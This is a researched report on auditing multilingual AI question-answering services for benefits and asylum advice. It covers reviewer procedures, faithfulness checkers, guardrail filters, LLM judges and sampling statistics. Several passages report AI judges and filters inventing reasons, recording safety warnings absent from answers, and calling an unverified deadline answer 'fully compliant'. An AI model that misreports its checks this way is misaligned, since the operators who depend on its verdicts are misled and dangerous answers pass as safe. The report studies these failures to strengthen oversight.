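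Next, a bilingual reviewer compares the displayed answer with the official passage. Ideally, the reviewer does not see the English draft at this stage, because someone who has just read a good draft may judge its translation too generously. The reviewer also compares the user's question with its English translation, because a mistranslated question can lead to an accurate answer to something the user didn't ask.

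The comparison has to use the final version of the answer. KrishokTech can shorten its answers for text messages after checking them. In a test on 100 long answers, cutting the text at 160 characters kept both the dose and the chemical's name in only 14 messages. The best shortening method kept both in 61, and that figure understates its performance because the scoring software recognised a chemical in only 67 of the original answers. An auditor who read only the full answers would have missed these losses.

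The reviewer then gives separate verdicts on facts, certainty and refusals. The failures in this table come from the earlier unemployment insurance example.

| Test | What the reviewer asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does the answer match the page on every deadline, amount and condition, and is anything important missing? | "Within 90 days" instead of "within 30 days" |
| Certainty | Does the answer sound more certain than the page, less certain or about the same? | "You are eligible" instead of "you may qualify" |
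| Refusals and abstentions | Should the system have answered? If it declined, does the user's version clearly say so? | "You do not qualify" instead of "we cannot tell whether you qualify" |

A single combined score could stay the same while a service made fewer errors about deadlines but dropped more hedges. To track changes in certainty, the operator can adapt Belem and colleagues' measure, the share of texts that sound more or less certain than their originals. Readers often disagree about how certain a text sounds, so at least two reviewers should judge each answer.

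Reviewers also need to record how serious each error is. *SEATauBench* used three grades: OK, a minor issue, and a major issue that could change the correct action or result. Confusing a gift card with a credit card was major. Translating "agent" into Vietnamese as a word that usually means a travel agent was minor, because the instructions still worked. A benefits service should count the omission of the word "may" as major when it could lead someone to stop looking for other help.

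Finally, the auditor works back through the stored texts to find where an error began. If the cause is unclear, the operator can replace one text at a time and rerun the system. For example, if a person translates the question and the system then gives the right answer, the automatic translation probably caused the error.

*SEATauBench* shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. Agents completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the rules, tools and database were in that language too. A team that changed only the language of the conversation would have thought the agents worked almost as well as in English.

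### Checking whether the source supports the answer

Researchers have studied part of this comparison since 2023, when Muller and colleagues built XOR-AttriQA, a collection of about 10,000 examples on which they based their findings about unsupported answers. One group of raters worked in the user's language, judging whether passages supported the answers, with foreign passages translated for them. Another group did this in English, with the questions and answers translated too.

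Disagreement between the two sets of judgments ranged from 4.1% of examples in Telugu to 10.5% in Finnish. One question asked how many countries there are in the United States, and the system answered "50." English speakers accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, but Telugu speakers didn't. Two careful audits can therefore differ by several percentage points, and an operator should give reviewers written rules for passages that match the question only loosely, as this one did.

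The English raters read a translation of the system's actual answer. This is a better check than reading the English draft because it can reveal errors made in translating that draft. It may be a reasonable stopgap for short facts when no bilingual reviewer is available, although translating the answer back into English can hide mistakes.

Muller and colleagues also trained PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 250 of the examples. It then correctly judged whether a passage supported an answer 92% to 96% of the time. But a simple program that only searched the passage for the answer's words scored 86% to 90%. High scores were easy to get partly because most passages didn't support the answer, so a checker could usually be right by rejecting most passages.

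In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) trained models to check summaries rather than short answers. They generated the training summaries with software, so they didn't need people to label examples in each language. Their models outperformed English checkers and checkers that translated everything first. They did better in languages that the underlying model knew well, so they will probably be weakest in languages where bilingual reviewers are hardest to find.

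The official page is usually in English, which helps. *ORBIT* (2026) tested small models that check claims against evidence in nine languages. One model scored 48 to 50 out of 100 across claims in five languages when the evidence was in English, but only 33 to 35 when it was in Tigrinya. The claims were all in widely used languages such as Spanish and Japanese, so a model might still have trouble checking an answer in Pashto. Even the better scores are too low to rely on.

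Changes to the content of evidence can mislead a checker more than the language it is written in. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models claims that fact-checkers had mostly found to be false. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right verdict on 80% of English claims, but this fell to 17% after Shah changed important details in the most relevant parts of the evidence.

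In an audit of faithfulness, though, a checker is supposed to follow the evidence it receives, so auditors should give it the original official text. A passage that a model has already translated or rewritten may contain the error the audit is meant to find.

Shah also tested whether translation helps the checker. Llama judged 18% of Romanian claims correctly, and 51% after machine translation into English. The gain for Qwen 2.5 7B was much smaller, from 34% to 43%. An operator who uses a small model as a checker should test it both with and without translation.

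Two other methods could give reviewers clues. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trains detectors for 30 European languages to mark the words a source doesn't support. In the unemployment example, such a detector could mark "90" for the reviewer, though it would first have to work in Pashto.

*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) estimates how much each document influenced a sentence. Models' reliance on the document they cited was clearest when that document was in English. If a service cites a Swahili guide, the answer may have come from an English page that says something similar. Correcting the Swahili guide might then leave the answer unchanged.

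### Safety filters and the language of their rules

Some services use a guardrail, a filter that checks each answer against a written policy before the user sees it. A guardrail could do part of an auditor's work on every answer, but only if its verdicts don't depend on which language is used.

Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, describes a test of this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Roya Pakzad of Taraaz developed the questions, which were about asylum, and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai developed the software. Three chatbots answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three filters then judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

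| Filter | Share of answers whose verdict changed with the policy's language |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% |
| Glider | 36% to 53% |

The ranges show differences between the chatbots. For FlowJudge and Glider, a change means a shift of at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-nano could only pass or fail an answer, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Glider ran only once, so some of its changes could be due to chance.

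FlowJudge's leniency partly explains the consistency that makes it look like the best choice. A filter that approved every answer would be perfectly consistent. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge gave them 4.65 with the English policy and 4.82 with the Farsi one.

The filters also gave reasons that didn't match the answers. One of Glider's reasons was that an answer misrepresented names, but those names weren't in the answer. One of FlowJudge's was that another answer discouraged the user from seeking medical help, which it hadn't done. Made-up reasons like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi, where an English-speaking operator would be least able to notice them.

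In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days there were to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The chatbots gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers didn't always match. FlowJudge couldn't look up the rule, yet it described an answer as factual and "fully compliant."

Mozilla.ai has since tried giving the judges web search. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) reports a session in which 35 people compared judges with and without it. The two kinds gave the same verdict 90% of the time. In one case, search revealed a factual error that the judge without it had missed.

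That 90% may understate the value of search, because one of the models, GPT-5 Nano, hardly used it, averaging 0.2 tool calls per run compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving the judge the official passage directly, since the pipeline's operator already has it.

### Where LLM judges and people disagree

LLM judges can catch a useful share of problems, but the share they miss varies between languages. In the humanitarian evaluation by Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation, linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy between the English and non-English answers in 241 cases. The LLM judge flagged 159, so it missed at least 82 of the cases the linguists flagged, or about a third.

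The judge sometimes recorded a safety warning that an answer didn't contain. This is a serious fault in an audit because it makes a dangerous answer look safe. Taraaz used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and the same model had written some of the answers, so its scores might have been biased towards those answers. The judge also had no search tool, so its scores for factual accuracy relied on what it had learned in training.

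Vij and colleagues report on the government institutes' tests in ten languages. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi, but on no more than 5% in four others. Disagreement was higher in Japanese than in Telugu even though Japanese has far more training text, so an operator can't assume that a judge will be reliable in every major language.

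The judge erred most often on answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. It could make a similar mistake on a benefits answer that begins by saying rules vary and then gives the wrong deadline.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Doğruöz and five co-authors (2026) warn that researchers who use LLM judges in low-resource languages often don't check them adequately against human judgments.

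A poor judge can also hide a gap between languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer multiple-choice questions in six languages. The judge marked 66% of a sample of answers as correct, while human reviewers marked 38% as correct. By the judge's marks, the models did 3.8 percentage points better on English questions than on Hindi ones. The gap was 19.8 points when the researchers compared the chosen option with the right one.

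On one set of questions with written answers, the same judge was too harsh in Hindi. The share of answers it marked correct was 14 points lower than the share people marked correct, but in English the two matched. An operator therefore can't correct a judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. In every language tested, a small model trained to judge truthfulness agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It may have done better than general models given a long list of criteria because it was trained for one narrow task.

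*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), which studied Finno-Ugric languages, recommends calibrating judges against human ratings in each language. For Pashto, an operator could have bilingual reviewers mark a few hundred answers, then count the errors the judge missed and the good answers it rejected. The operator would need to repeat this whenever the judge or the answering model changed.

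A judge that passes this test could read every answer and send suspicious ones to a person. The published error rate should still come from a random sample that people have checked. In US health programmes, a machine's approval wouldn't satisfy the requirement for human review.

### A narrow check that works fairly well

Automated checks work better when they have one precise thing to compare. KrishokTech's dosage verifier compares each pesticide or fertilizer dose in a draft with the retrieved passage and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural research institutes permit. It deletes the sentence if the dose has no support or falls outside the range.

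Reza and colleagues inserted 118 dosage errors into 38 correct answers. The verifier caught 114 of the errors, or 97%, and rejected none of the original answers. They then built a larger test from 88 official passages, and the verifier caught 296 of its 350 errors, or 85%.

| Error in the larger test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 76 of 76 |
| Dose too low | 67 of 67 |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
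| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented waiting time between spraying and harvest | 65% |

The verifier detects wrong numbers very well but is weaker when the number is right and the text around it is wrong. A similar check on benefits answers would probably catch "90 days" in place of "30 days" more reliably than it would catch "30 weeks" or an invented deadline. It would also need separate rules for "within" and "after."

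The researchers planted these errors, so the rates may not hold for mistakes that models make naturally. The system also works from Bengali guidance, so the verifier didn't have to compare texts in different languages. A version for Pashto would need a list that matches ۳۰ to 30 and includes the Pashto words for days, weeks and months. A bilingual person could prepare this list fairly quickly.

The check takes about five milliseconds, so a service can run it on every answer. Deleting the sentence may be the wrong response in answers about benefits, though, because a person who hears no deadline could assume there isn't one. A safer system would replace the sentence with approved text that gives the office's phone number and says a deadline may apply.

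*SEATauBench* divides the work between software and people in a similar way. The software compared names, numbers, dates and codes in all 11,416 pairs of original and translated text. It also found 2,849 places where a product's name in an order didn't match its name in the catalogue. Native speakers then read a sample for meaning and natural wording.

### How many answers to check

Reviewers can't read every translation, so *SEATauBench* used acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Each language had roughly 1,300 different translated texts. The researchers wanted to be 95% sure of rejecting a language if at least 5% of its texts had major issues.

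The method sets a limit, c, on how many major issues the sample may contain. It is the largest whole number for which

P(X ≤ c) ≤ 0.05

where X is the number of major issues in a random sample from a batch in which 5% of the texts have one. In other words, a batch that bad should slip through no more than one time in 20.

| Language | Texts reviewed | Major issues found | Most allowed (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
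| Indonesian | 254 | 2 | 7 |
| Thai | 200 | 0 | 5 |
| Filipino | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 167 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese | 200 | 1 | 5 |

All five languages passed. The calculation requires a random sample, but only 90 or 91 of the texts in each language were drawn at random. The researchers chose some of the others to cover more kinds of text. The result still holds, because the same formula would allow one major issue in the randomly drawn texts alone, and no language had more than one among them.

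Indonesian passed this stricter test only because the researchers reclassified five texts in its random sample that reviewers had first marked as having major issues. They did so mostly because the system was supposed to translate those labels and could convert them back. That seems reasonable, but it shows that the result can depend heavily on how a major issue is defined. An operator should settle the definition before the review begins and publish any later changes.

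A limit of 5% is also generous for official advice, since it could let through almost one seriously wrong answer in 20. To rule out a rate of 1%, a service needs about 300 answers with no errors. If 1% of all answers were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 answers, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. The limit is higher if reviewers find errors.

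| Errors found in 300 answers | Rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Each language needs its own sample, because good answers in Spanish are little evidence of good answers in Pashto. A service with 20 languages therefore needs 6,000 checks, 300 for each. If it spread 300 checks over all 20, each language would get 15, and finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 18%. With four answers per language, roughly what AI Answers had in its second trial, half the service's answers in a language could be wrong even if all four in the sample were correct.

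Auditors can check fewer answers in a language with few users. If a service gave only 400 answers in Pashto in a year, a random sample of 211 with no bad answers would be enough to rule out four or more bad ones among the 400. The earlier formula covers such cases because it accounts for the size of the batch.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, a sample of 300 in which they find no errors rules out error rates above about 1.25% instead of 1%. The operator can estimate the share of errors reviewers miss by including a few known errors in the material they check.

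An operator should also keep the random sample apart from answers picked because they looked suspicious. Reviewing suspicious answers is the quickest way to find faults to fix, but mixing them into the sample would make the service look worse than it is. The service would look better than it is if the sample left out difficult questions.

### Who should run the audit

The operator must take part because it holds the stored texts, but it also has a reason to want a good score. A sensible arrangement would be for the operator to supply the records and an outside group to draw the sample and choose the reviewers. Outsiders without access to the records can still ask the service test questions and compare its answers with official pages, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did with election questions. They can report wrong answers this way, but they can't see which step caused them.

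Reviewers need to know the users' situation as well as their language. Canadian reviewers who tested models in Cantonese for Vij and colleagues found that a question about copying "The Waste Land" no longer tested copyright, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* argues that local experts and language speakers should help design and run tests. A health test translated from English, for instance, may leave out what people in India ask about tuberculosis.

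An audit of answers about asylum needs linguists who have worked with people in crisis, as Respond Crisis Translation recommends. It also needs subject experts to spot official pages that are out of date.

Finding reviewers is often harder than paying them. *SEATauBench* leaves out Malay and Lao because the team had too few native speakers to review them. Sharing the work can help. In the government institutes' tests, each institute annotated one to three languages using common guidelines. Public services in several countries could similarly share a panel of Pashto reviewers, as long as each country's experts checked its own rules.

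*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends public money for open test sets and for long-term annotation in endangered languages. Public funding makes sense for languages where no single service has enough users to justify a permanent reviewer.

### What to publish for each language

A single accuracy figure for the whole service tells a Pashto speaker almost nothing. For each language, an operator should publish:

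- how many answers it gave, how many reviewers checked, and how it chose them
- the number of serious errors in facts, in certainty and in refusals, with an upper limit for the true rate
- whether the reviewers read the answer that users received or only an English version
- how often any LLM judge missed errors or rejected good answers in that language
- the dates of the audit and the versions of the models
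- what it corrected, and whether it told the people who had received wrong answers

Yeom and colleagues recommend reporting the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, the language of the instructions to the checker, and the language the model actually answered in. Their results changed when any of the first three did. The fourth also matters because only 61% of the answers their reviewers checked were in the requested language.

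The operator should also report scores for different qualities separately. In Shah's study, LLM judges marked the models' explanations on five points, including political and social bias. From English to Romanian, the total mark fell by 29%, while the share of correct verdicts fell by 62%. The total fell less partly because it included the marks for bias, which hardly changed. A benefits service that averaged politeness with accuracy could understate a fall in accuracy in the same way.

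Telling users about a mistake is harder than fixing a page, but a WhatsApp or telephone service may still have their numbers and could send them a short correction written by a bilingual person. Someone who was given the wrong application deadline can still apply if the correction arrives in time.

### The cost objection

Six thousand checks would take a charity or a small government office 200 hours at two minutes each, the figure used earlier for reviewing an answer. Careful comparison with a page may take longer. At five minutes each, the total would be 500 hours, or 25 hours for each language.

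That takes far less work than checking every answer. The service in the earlier example gave 10,000 answers a day, so one day of full review would take more work than the whole audit. But full review can stop a wrong answer before anyone reads it, while an audit finds it afterwards and mainly protects the people who ask later.

A service without the budget for 300 checks per language could start with 59, or 1,180 checks across 20 languages. If all 59 answers in a language were sound, the service could rule out an error rate of 5% or more in that language with 95% confidence. It could then check more answers in languages where it found errors, and more answers to questions about deadlines, money or safety.

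The saved questions also reduce the work of later audits. When a supplier updates a model, the operator can run the same questions again and have reviewers read only the answers that changed in meaning. The operator would still need some new questions each time, because engineers tend to fix the answers to questions they know about.

Some operators won't be able to find a qualified reviewer they can afford for a particular language, so they will have no good way of knowing whether the answers in it are safe. For that language, they would do better to offer a phone number and a small set of answers that a translator has approved once than to translate new advice that nobody can check.
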